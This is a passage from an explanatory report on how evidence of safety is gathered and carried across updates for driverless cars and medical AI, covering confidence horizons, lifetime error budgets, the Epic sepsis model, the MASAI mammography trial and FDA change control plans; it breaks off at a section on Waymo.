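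Bishop and colleagues list the starting confidence needed for a range of horizons. These are some of their values for an assessor who wants to be 95 percent sure of no accident.

| Future driving, as a multiple of past driving | Starting confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95 percent |
| 10 | 93 percent |
| 5 | 92 percent |
| 1 | 82 percent |
| 0.5 | 72 percent |
| 0.2 | 50 percent |

To be 95 percent confident about a distance a hundred times as long as the one already driven, the assessor must have been 95 percent sure at the start that the car was not dangerous, so the clean record adds almost nothing. The record adds a lot over a short distance, because an assessor who started with even odds that the car was dangerous can be 95 percent confident about a further distance one fifth as long as the one already driven.

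The method does not create evidence from nothing, so how quickly the developer can expand depends on its starting confidence. With 92 percent confidence, the total distance can grow sixfold at each step, and going from 1,000 miles to a million takes four steps. With 50 percent, it can grow by only a fifth at each step, and the same expansion takes 38 steps.

### When the fleet keeps growing

If the fleet stays the same size, a horizon in miles can be converted into months. With k = 5, a two-month pilot gives the developer enough confidence for the next ten months. A growing fleet covers the same miles sooner.

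Suppose a factory adds the same number of cars every month. The total distance then grows with the square of the time, because the number of cars and the time they have spent on the road both increase. For the total to reach k + 1 times its present value, the time since production began has to grow by a factor of √(k + 1):

calendar horizon = (√(k + 1) − 1) × time since production began

With k = 5 this is 1.45, so a year without an accident covers roughly the next 17 months instead of the next five years. The number of cars the factory adds each month makes no difference, as long as it stays constant.

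An increase in production shortens the horizon suddenly. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles of a specialised type for two years and then starts building ten a month. The pilot provides 600 vehicle-months of confidence, which would last the original five vehicles ten years but lasts ten months once production starts. If the company builds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. A company can therefore choose a production rate that leaves it enough time to react.

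Bishop and colleagues note that the rule for the horizon depends on how the fleet grows. If a fleet doubles at regular intervals, the horizon stops getting longer. For k = 5, it ends when the total distance reaches six times its present value, which always takes about 2.6 more doublings. According to the *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (SFCTA, 2025), a proposal from San Francisco's county transportation authority, driverless trips in the city rose from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024, doubling about every five months. At this pace, this horizon would stay at about a year however long the record became.

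### One, three and nine cars

The paper also gives an example for ordinary road cars, where nobody could claim a high probability that there are no dangerous faults. The assessor is instead 80 percent confident that the car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. Bishop and colleagues describe this rate as near the human average, so they must mean fatal accidents. A car that met this limit would have about a 1 percent chance of a fatal accident in its first million kilometres, which is small enough to ignore when the assessor requires only 90 percent confidence. With these figures, k is 3.

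Each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month.

| Month | Cars | Vehicle-months completed | Further vehicle-months covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

After the first month, the developer can run three cars for a month. After the second month, the rule would allow twelve, but the example uses nine. If the fleet stays at nine, the 39 vehicle-months take 4.3 months.

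The figures are less cautious than they look, because 13 vehicle-months are only 130,000 kilometres. The worst case behind the 90 percent figure, which the assessor has not ruled out, is a car that kills someone about every 260,000 kilometres, more than 500 times as often as human drivers in the United States. Under the rule, the chance of a death over the next 39 vehicle-months can be as high as 10 percent, compared with about 0.3 percent for human drivers over the same distance. The real risk may be much lower than the worst case, but the clean record is too short to show it.

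### What has to stay the same

The calculation needs a starting confidence that the assessor can justify. Bishop and colleagues point out that even expensive, carefully checked systems have had very large faults. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. They think a substantial probability of no dangerous fault is plausible for a simple safety monitor on a truck in a mine, where few kinds of hazard occur, but they do not claim this for cars in ordinary traffic.

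If the assessor can claim only that the risk is below some limit, more driving cannot justify a lower limit, as in the road-testing calculation by Zhao and colleagues. The developer needs other evidence for that, such as more simulation or proofs about parts of the system.

The conditions must also stay the same. A summer record does not cover winter, and one test car cannot sample every district where a fleet will later drive. The method treats trips as independent, an approximation its authors consider tolerable when accidents are rare. Salako and Muhammad's calculation about long runs of easy driving is a reason for caution here, because a clean record may come mostly from easy conditions.

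Under the method of Bishop and colleagues, a single accident reduces confidence in a car's safety to zero. This is reasonable early on, since a death in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car meant to have one in 100 million. But even a car that meets its target will eventually cause a death. A fleet with one death per 100 million miles has about a 10 percent chance of a death within 10 million miles, and about a 50 percent chance within 70 million. After billions of miles, ordinary statistics on the death rate are enough. Bishop and colleagues say their method is not yet adequate for the period in between.

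They conclude that it suits specialised vehicles in controlled places throughout their service life, but suits cars for public roads only in their early months.

### Koopman's objection

Koopman thinks the approach is wrong even for the early months. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk summary, he argues that relying on accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes road users to undue risk. He sees the same problem in "probably perfect" arguments, which start from a probability that the system has no dangerous fault, and in phased releases of software updates.

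The first car released has no record, so an assessor has only their starting confidence in it. An assessor who is 80 percent sure that it is safe has to accept that it may be dangerous. Staged release limits the total harm, but Koopman is concerned with whether the first car should be on the road without a driver at all.

Bishop and colleagues write that nobody would start even a small trial without confidence from good development practice and thorough checking, and that how much confidence such evidence deserves is a separate problem. One of them, Strigini (2023), asks in workshop slides who would feel like defending "gambling with people's lives". He suggests that people can accept a low probability of accidents but are uneasy when they don't know what that probability is. An assessor who refuses to state the uncertainty is still gambling, and stating it at least lets others object.

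Koopman describes bootstrapping on the safety case as a potentially better alternative to bootstrapping on vehicle testing. This could mean widening the deployment when the claims in the safety case hold up, rather than after a certain number of miles without an accident. If one claim is that the car recognises wheelchair users at 40 metres, a safety performance indicator for that claim could cross its threshold after a few late detections. The nine-car fleet's 130,000 kilometres provide almost no evidence about deaths, but they could include thousands of encounters that test claims like this one.

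Another limit of the safety case is that it includes only the hazards that someone thought of. An unlisted hazard would first show up as an accident or a near miss, which counting outcomes would detect. Koopman's summary also has no formula for how fast a fleet may grow as claims hold up. The two approaches can work together, with the safety case supplying the starting confidence and the horizon setting an upper limit on expansion. Bishop and colleagues describe their work as part of the same effort as Koopman's.

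### Carrying a record over to a new version

The horizon assumes that the car does not change, but a developer who is still working on it changes it constantly. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, that every software update, perhaps every week, could invalidate the earlier experience. If nothing carries over, each new version starts with zero miles, and the confidence drops back to P. With P at 90 percent, every release would have up to a one in ten chance of containing a dangerous fault.

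*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a review of methods for each stage of development, found few methods for updating models in service, and these typically could not provide the assurance that safety-critical systems need.

Bishop and colleagues describe a way to count the old version's miles toward the new version's record, provided the developer can convincingly show that the new version is at least as safe. Any error is then on the side of caution, because the new version may be safer than its record.

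Nobody can be certain that an update does no harm, so the calculation has to include that doubt. Suppose the old version has a 6 percent chance of an accident over the planned driving, and the assessor is 95 percent sure that the new version is no worse. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that a worse version would certainly have an accident, the total risk is at most 6 plus 5, or 11 percent. Each further update with the same doubt adds 5 percentage points to this limit, which reaches 31 percent after five updates in total. Researchers, including Zhao, Salako and colleagues, have developed less crude ways to carry evidence across versions, but Bishop and colleagues say they still need to work out how to combine these with the confidence horizon.

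Repairs need the same scrutiny as other updates. Engineers normally fix the cause of an accident, and if each fix had some chance of removing a fault, the total number of accidents over the system's life would be limited. With machine learning, repairs may instead make the accident rate go up and down with no clear improvement.

### Why repeated tests add up

A developer could release each new version only if it passes a test that has at most a 5 percent chance of approving an unsafe one. That limit applies to each test separately, so if every candidate were unsafe, the chance that at least one got through could reach 40 percent after ten tests and 93 percent after a year of weekly tests.

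Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, fix this by setting one error budget for all the tests that will ever take place. If j tests have come before, the next test gets this share of the budget:

1 / ((j + 1)(j + 2))

The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Each equals 1/(j + 1) − 1/(j + 2), with j counted from 0, so everything in the sum cancels except the first and last terms. After n tests, the developer has used 1 − 1/(n + 1) of the budget, which is always less than 1. With a total budget of 5 percent, the chance of ever approving an unsafe version therefore stays below 5 percent, however many updates the developer releases.

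Later tests have to be much stricter but not much longer, because the required length of a failure-free test depends on the logarithm of the allowed error.

| Test | Share of the budget | Allowed error, from a total of 5 percent | Length of a failure-free test, compared with an ordinary 5 percent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 2.5 percent | 1.2 times |
| 2nd | 1/6 | 0.8 percent | 1.6 times |
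| 10th | 1/110 | 0.05 percent | 2.6 times |
| 52nd | 1/2,756 | 0.002 percent | 3.6 times |

An error budget adds few miles of testing if the ordinary test is short. If the test counts deaths, the ordinary version already takes 275 million miles, and the 52nd weekly update would need about a billion. The budget is therefore practical only for frequent events, such as hard braking or near misses, which leaves the problem of how well these predict deaths.

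### Testing a new version on the old version's logs

Tangri and Calliess also propose Dejavu, a method for testing a candidate before it controls anything. The method assumes that a safe version is already in service and that developers have trained its replacement in a simulator. The test uses only recordings of the old version at work.

The method estimates how much harm the new version would cause by taking a weighted average of the harm recorded under the old one. Both versions must choose actions with known probabilities. Suppose that in a certain situation the old version slows down 20 percent of the time and the new one would do so 60 percent of the time. Each recording in which the old version slowed down then counts three times. Each recording in which it kept its speed counts half, because the old version did that 80 percent of the time and the new one would do it 40 percent of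 the time. This is importance sampling, which simulators use to make dangerous events more common, applied to recorded decisions. The guarantee does not depend on a simulator's accuracy, because the evidence comes from real operation.

The recordings contain no evidence about actions the old version never takes. The weights also multiply over a series of decisions. If the new version is 10 percent more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the weight for the whole recording is nearly 14,000, and a few such recordings would dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the weights and train the new version to stay close to the old one, so Dejavu suits many small changes better than a large redesign.

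Testers also want to check the results as recordings arrive and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. With an ordinary test, this gives an unsafe version extra chances to pass. Dejavu avoids the problem with a calculation that works like a series of bets. Suppose the limit is a violation in one trip in ten. The tester starts with one unit of money and multiplies it by 1.1 after each clean trip and by 0.1 after each violation. For a car exactly at the limit, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the bet is fair. For a worse car, the bet loses on average. In both cases, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. Reaching 20 is evidence, at the 5 percent level, that the car is within the limit. This takes 32 clean trips if there are no violations, compared with 29 if the tester fixes the number of trips in advance. With one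 violation, it takes 56 clean trips.

Dejavu saves data in two other ways. If a candidate fails, Dejavu can test the next one on the same recordings. If a candidate passes, its share of the error budget transfers to the next test. This is valid because approving a safe version is not an error and so uses none of the budget, and if the version was unsafe, the guarantee had already failed.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a simulated running robot with a speed limit, a simulated robot that had to avoid hazardous areas, and a small simulated grid of icy tiles. For each task, they used one simulated environment as the real world and trained the candidates in another that they had deliberately made too optimistic. Over 20 training runs per task, Dejavu met its safety guarantee and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. A method that learned directly in the "real" environment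 earned the most reward but often broke the safety limit.

According to the paper, the main limitation is the amount of data needed. The guarantee also assumes separate runs that start from the same range of conditions in a world that does not change, and the paper notes that many systems in continuous operation meet neither requirement. "Safe" here means that the average cost is below a limit, so a version could be safe in this sense and still be worse for wheelchair users.

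### Choosing when to update

A developer can also limit the risk by updating less often, since a candidate trained on much more data is more likely to be a real improvement. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) calculate a schedule of updates in advance, as some medical regulators allow manufacturers to do with planned changes. The developer sets a limit on the expected number of updates that perform worse than the version they replace.

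The method uses earlier training histories to estimate, for every possible pair of update dates, the benefit of keeping a version in use between those dates and the chance that its replacement is worse. A schedule is a path from the first date to the last, and an algorithm finds the path with the greatest total benefit whose risks add up to no more than the risk budget.

For a long programme, the best waiting time between updates is roughly proportional to

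log(T / ε) × (σ / μ)²

Here T is the number of periods, ε is the budget for expected harmful updates, μ is the average improvement per period and σ is the size of the random variation in it. If μ/σ is halved, the developer should wait about four times as long. A stricter budget lengthens the wait much less. With 100 periods, cutting ε from 1 to 0.01 only doubles the wait.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules on simulated learning problems and on records from the International Stroke Trial, a large study of aspirin and heparin. At every budget tested, the schedules did at least as well as updating at fixed intervals and as two other rules. In the simulated problem with the clearest improvements, at a budget of 0.01, the schedule achieved 82 percent of the gain from updating at every opportunity, compared with 53 percent for fixed intervals.

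The budget counts harmful updates but, as the authors acknowledge, ignores how harmful each one is. If the developer measures performance by a single score, an update that slightly lengthens journeys could count the same as one that stops the car from recognising cyclists. The estimates also depend on having many past training histories that resemble the future one. The method assumes that the choice of version does not affect the data for training the next one. A fleet that learns from its own driving breaks this assumption, because the version in service affects which situations the cars get into.

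### Limiting how far a new version departs from the old one

A developer can allow a new version to differ from the old one by a limited amount, instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) caps how much more often the new version may take any action than the old one did. With a cap of 2, an action that the old version took 10 percent of the time can occur at most about 20 percent of the time. A cap near zero produces nearly the same behavior as the old version, and a very high cap leaves the new version unrestricted.

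The method for choosing the cap builds on conformal risk control, which sets an adjustable threshold from a sample of test cases. In the simplest version, the tester counts the failures in the sample, adds one for the next, unseen case, and divides by the total number of cases, including the unseen one. The resulting rate must stay within the limit. With 999 cases and a limit of 1 percent, the sample may contain at most nine failures, because nine plus one is 1 percent of 1,000. The guarantee covers the average risk on the next case, if that case comes from the same source as the sample.

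The standard method assumes that moving the threshold in the safe direction never increases the risk. This assumption can fail for a new version of a system, where the risk might rise with a little more freedom and then fall with a lot more. Prinster and colleagues therefore start from the safe end and raise the cap only while every setting along the way stays within the limit. They estimate the new version's risk by weighting the old version's records, as Dejavu does.

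The method has been applied to medical question answering, choosing which data to collect, and designing biological molecules. In the molecule task, a moderate limit on risk sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that could not work. None of these tasks resembles driving. The method also assumes that the surroundings do not change, and it never allows an action that the old version would not have taken, so a car that had never learned to pull over for an ambulance could not learn to do so.

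### The order of steps

There seems to be no literature under the name "concurrent development and deployment", and published proposals each set out steps for a different part of the work. Tangri and Calliess describe a loop in which developers train a candidate version in simulation, freeze it, test it on the current version's recordings, release or reject it, and start again. *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps* (2021) covers the safety analysis that must accompany each release when software is developed and operated in one continuous cycle, a practice known as DevOps. It sketches a pipeline that repeats the safety assessment using models of how faults arise in each component, linked to a machine-readable safety case. Engineers told Nouri and colleagues that a hazard analysis takes weeks or months. The pipeline could shorten this, but the paper leaves extending it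 to machine learning for future research.

San Francisco's proposal comes closest to a complete sequence for expanding a fleet of self-driving cars. It has five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service without one. Each stage limits the number of cars, hours, area, top speed, road types and weather, and the limits loosen at each stage. To advance, a company must meet standards over a set number of miles for collisions, obstruction of emergency services, unplanned stops, disengagements (when the automated system gives up control) and cars that staff have to retrieve. The regulator can also place a company on provisional status or send it back a stage.

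The transportation authority says the framework is mainly for managing risk and does not offer statistical proof that a car is safe. Its numerical standards are placeholders. The authority tested the framework on an invented company because the data companies must report were not detailed enough to use a real one. The authority also has an interest in the outcome, since cities in California have little control over driverless cars on their streets. When the authority published the proposal, the state had permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, but required no minimum safety performance for any of them.

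A regulator at such a gate needs a way to say that the evidence is still insufficient. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses three outcomes: approve, reject or continue testing. Jiang and Yang point out that 200 safe landings out of 200 justify much more confidence than ten out of ten, although the success rate is the same. If every success rate is considered equally likely before testing, ten out of ten gives only a 43 percent chance that the controller lands safely at least 95 percent of the time. With 200 out of 200, the chance is above 99.99 percent. Jiang and Yang tested the rule only in a simplified landing simulation.

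These proposals fit together, but only if the developer changes one thing at a time. A driving record counts towards the confidence horizon if the car and its surroundings stay the same. When a company releases a new version and opens a new district in the same week, it loses the record for both reasons, and if near misses then increase, it cannot easily tell which change caused them. A workable order would be:

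1. Freeze the new version, and repeat the safety analysis for everything the change affects.
2. Test it on the current version's recordings, using a lifetime error budget.
3. Run it in a few cars, on the same streets and at the same hours as the current version.
4. Approve it for the whole fleet, reject it or continue the trial.
5. Once the fleet has a record with the approved version, loosen one limit, such as the hours or the number of cars, and stay within the confidence horizon.
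6. Go back a stage if a safety performance indicator crosses its threshold.

This order conflicts with frequent updates. A developer that releases a new version every week will seldom reach the fifth step, unless it can show each time that the new version is no worse. Pausing updates for a few months would solve this but would delay fixes for faults that have just appeared as the fleet grows.

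## Clinical trials and pre-approved updates in medicine

Developers of medical AI face the same conflict between gathering evidence and changing the product, but they can measure harm much sooner. Of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening in Sweden, one or two get a negative result but develop breast cancer before the next round. A study of 100,000 women therefore yields well over a hundred such cancers within two years, enough to compare two ways of reading the images. Human drivers in the United States cover about 16 billion miles before as many people die on the roads.

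### From old records to a trial

Evidence for a medical model, such as one that warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), usually comes in five steps. The developers first test the model on old patient records that they kept out of training (a retrospective test). Other researchers then repeat the test at hospitals that supplied none of the training data (external validation). Next comes a silent trial, medicine's term for shadow mode, on current patients. A randomised trial then assigns patients by chance to care with or without the model and compares their outcomes. Finally, the model should be monitored for as long as a hospital uses it.

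The later steps catch problems that the earlier ones cannot. An old record may list a blood result under the time the blood was drawn, even though the laboratory reported it two hours later. A retrospective test would then give the model information it could not have had at the bedside, and a silent trial would expose the mistake. But a silent trial cannot show whether doctors would believe an alert or treat the patient differently. Testing that requires showing staff the alerts and randomly assigning which patients get them, because hospitals or doctors who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't.

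Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without checking them on their own patients.

### A sepsis model that hospitals adopted before outsiders tested it

Epic Systems sells the patient record software that more than half of US hospitals use. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built its first sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

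Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at its own hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 percent), and only 843 of the stays with alerts, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

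Even this overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors were already treating most of those 843 patients. Only 183 had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to reach one patient whose treatment the model could have changed.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons why Epic's model performed worse than claimed. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign differently. It had also set the start of sepsis at the time a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Wong and colleagues add that the model used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the order would raise the score, and an evaluation could count the high score as a successful prediction. The Michigan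 team excluded scores that came after a doctor had acted.

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic had in effect measured how well the model agreed with doctors who already suspected sepsis, but hospitals needed a warning before that point.

University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across the external validations cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

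### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. In February 2026, Wong and colleagues published the first large independent test at several health systems, covering 227,091 hospital visits.

The new model was better than the old one at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model on the same patients. To compare the sites, the team set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

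| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60 percent of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13 percent |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26 percent |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25 percent |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20 percent |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60 percent of its cases. A high AUC also does not guarantee useful alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but only one in five flagged patients had sepsis, because fewer than 2 percent of its patients had the condition.

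The unit of measurement matters as much here as it does for a pedestrian detector, whose errors per image are a poor guide to errors per person. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If each score is evaluated separately, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours. The percentages also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30 percent of all cases at Michigan.

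Wong and colleagues write that running both models silently at the same time would have been ideal but was not feasible because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Instead, the new model triggered alerts and only the old one ran silently.

This matters because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to do both could therefore contribute to its being counted as correct, which cannot happen in a silent trial. The rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, so the effect was probably small. The definition also excludes patients whose sepsis went untreated.

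The study does not show whether the alerts save lives, because Wong and colleagues did not design it to measure deaths.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial tested AI as part of care. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the other, AI software marked suspicious areas and gave the mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

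The trial mainly aimed to find out whether fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that summarises the trial's earlier findings.

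| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the counts underlying the second row (82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without) and a 44 percent drop in the radiologists' reading work.

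The 12 percent drop in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. This was a non-inferiority trial, in which the researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent. The result narrowly met that limit. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the upper end of the range would have been an increase of about 33 percent, and the trial would have failed to show that AI was no worse. A trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to distinguish a true 12 percent reduction from chance.

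The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers. Most of the rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and sensitivity would still have reached about 78 percent if interval cancers had not fallen.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, the rest of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening, later still, or never. Some cancers grow so slowly that they never cause harm, and finding them only leads to needless treatment. The position paper takes the results as a sign of real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening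 rounds, and eventually data on deaths, would settle whether the extra detections benefit women.

MASAI also shows why a good score on old images is not enough. In the trial, where radiologists decided whom to call back, the number of interval cancers fell by an estimated 12 percent, and may not have fallen at all. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study of old mammograms, suggests that the software could prevent nearly half of these cancers, because the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45 percent of the women who later had one.

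A woman with a high score is called back only if a radiologist also sees something suspicious. Nearly half is also an upper limit, because the software gives its highest score to many healthy women.

The same Norwegian study shows how quickly a trial can fall behind the product. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 1.7 gave the highest score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5 percent. The newer version would send more women with cancer to a second reader, so it is probably better, but the randomised evidence is for the older one.

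### What a developer must specify in advance

The MASAI trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021, and its final results appeared in January 2026. Nobody can run a trial that long for every new version. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let the agency approve a list of future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the plan should contain. The plan is optional and the guidance is not binding, but a developer with an approved plan must follow that plan.

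The plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, which the FDA wants to be few, specific and testable by the developer. The developer also states whether people or software will make each change, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version. This last point would matter for a model like Epic's, which each hospital adjusts to its own patients.

The second part is the protocol for making and checking each change. It covers how the developer will collect new data, keep test patients separate from training patients, retrain the model, release the update, and inform users. It also sets the results each new version must achieve. If a version misses these targets, the developer must record the failure and not release that version. The developer may test again only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. For a long series of updates, the developer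 would also need something like a lifetime error budget.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of cancers, and the developer may release any version at most 2 points worse than the last. After five updates that each pass, the model could find only 80 percent. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original would stop the decline at 88 percent.

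The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk that the device will work less well for some groups of patients. It also covers how the changes interact and what their combined effect is.

### Changes outside the plan

A maker cannot use a plan to change what the device is for. The FDA says it would have difficulty judging in advance whether a device would remain safe in a new use. In a 2025 webinar, the FDA described an example plan for an imaging system that uses a drug to help highlight possible cancers. The plan lets the maker speed up detection if accuracy stays above a set level.

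| Change | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more patients of the kind already approved | Can be in a plan |
| Accept images from another make of scanner | Can be in a plan |
| Improve results for a subgroup that the first data covered poorly | Can be in a plan |
| Detect lesions 20 percent faster with equivalent accuracy | Covered by the plan in the FDA's example |
| Use the system with a different dose of the drug | New application |
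| Use the device for a new purpose | New application |
| Alter the plan itself | Generally a new application |

Under the plan, a device could in principle update itself. The FDA says it will consider such proposals and suggests that developers set firm limits on what the software may change. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a plan is not blanket permission for a device to learn by itself or for a developer to replace the model.

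The EU AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the developer defined the change in the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

### How developers use the plans

By December 2024, the FDA had authorised change plans through all three of its main routes to market, according to Healthcare Dive. One of these plans covers Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under the plan. The new version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets on patients whose data had not been used to train it, and do no worse than the previous version in each subgroup. These targets measure diagnostic accuracy,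 so meeting them does not show that patients fare better.

The original approval may not show that either. The most common route, called 510(k), requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clinical tests can be part of the evidence but do not have to be. The FDA recommends testing on patients from hospitals other than those that supplied the training data, which would make external validation part of the application. If Epic had tested its first model that way, using Michigan's definition of sepsis, it might have found the weakness before hundreds of hospitals began using the model.

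The FDA had authorised fewer than 100 medical devices with machine learning by 2018 and 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after approval, reports that the total exceeded 1,500 by June 2026. Developers generally freeze the models after authorisation, so few if any keep learning from new patients' data.

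*AEGIS* also points out that the FDA's database of adverse events does not record gradual declines in a model's performance, because they are not reportable events. If a mammography model's sensitivity fell from 80 to 74 percent, no single missed cancer would look like a malfunction, since radiologists miss cancers too. In draft guidance issued in 2025, the FDA asks developers for plans to detect changes in the data after release, according to *From Bench to Bedside*.

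### What carries over to cars and aircraft

The change plan would transfer to cars fairly easily, with the operational design domain taking the place of the intended use. Under such a plan, a carmaker could retrain its pedestrian detector on more images from the same camera, provided that the new version stayed within set limits on missed pedestrians at each distance and for each group, including wheelchair users. The carmaker would need a new application to cover higher speeds or a new city. The plan also needs an authority that sets the limits and can refuse a release.

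Test targets mean less for a car, however. A biopsy can confirm whether a mammogram was read correctly, and the share of cancers found is close to what patients care about. The share of pedestrians a detector finds in a set of images is a much less direct measure of how many people the car will hit.

Randomised trials can be used in other safety-critical fields only when the outcome is common. The table shows how much exposure each group would need to produce 93 events, the number of interval cancers in the standard group of the MASAI trial.

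| Outcome | Rate | Exposure needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancer after standard screening | 1.76 per 1,000 women | 53,000 women |
| Reported crash, human drivers | 190 per 100 million miles | 49 million miles |
| Road death, human drivers | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 8.5 billion miles |
| Catastrophic failure at aviation's limit | 1 per billion flight hours | 93 billion flight hours |

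Even that much exposure would give only the precision of MASAI, which could barely exclude a 20 percent increase in harm.

A trial can also miss a rare fault in a system that does well on average. If an error in the software harmed one woman in 100,000, MASAI's AI group would probably have included no such case, and even if one had occurred, a single extra cancer among 82 would not have stood out. Aircraft designers must rule out much rarer failures, so they can use trials only to test everyday matters, such as how often a warning system distracts pilots with false alarms.

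A carmaker with a large fleet could still run a randomized trial by assigning software versions to its cars at random. The two groups would drive in the same cities, seasons and traffic, avoiding much of the difficulty of comparing robotaxis with human drivers. With 49 million miles in each group, the company could compare crashes, and with far fewer it could compare hard braking. To draw conclusions about deaths, it would have to assume that the new version's crashes are no deadlier than the old one's.

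## What the records of robotaxi fleets show

The published evidence on driverless cars comes from comparing the crashes of fleets in service with the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, not from randomised trials. Almost all of this evidence concerns Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, because Waymo publishes its mileage and its competitors publish little or none.

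### How Waymo expanded

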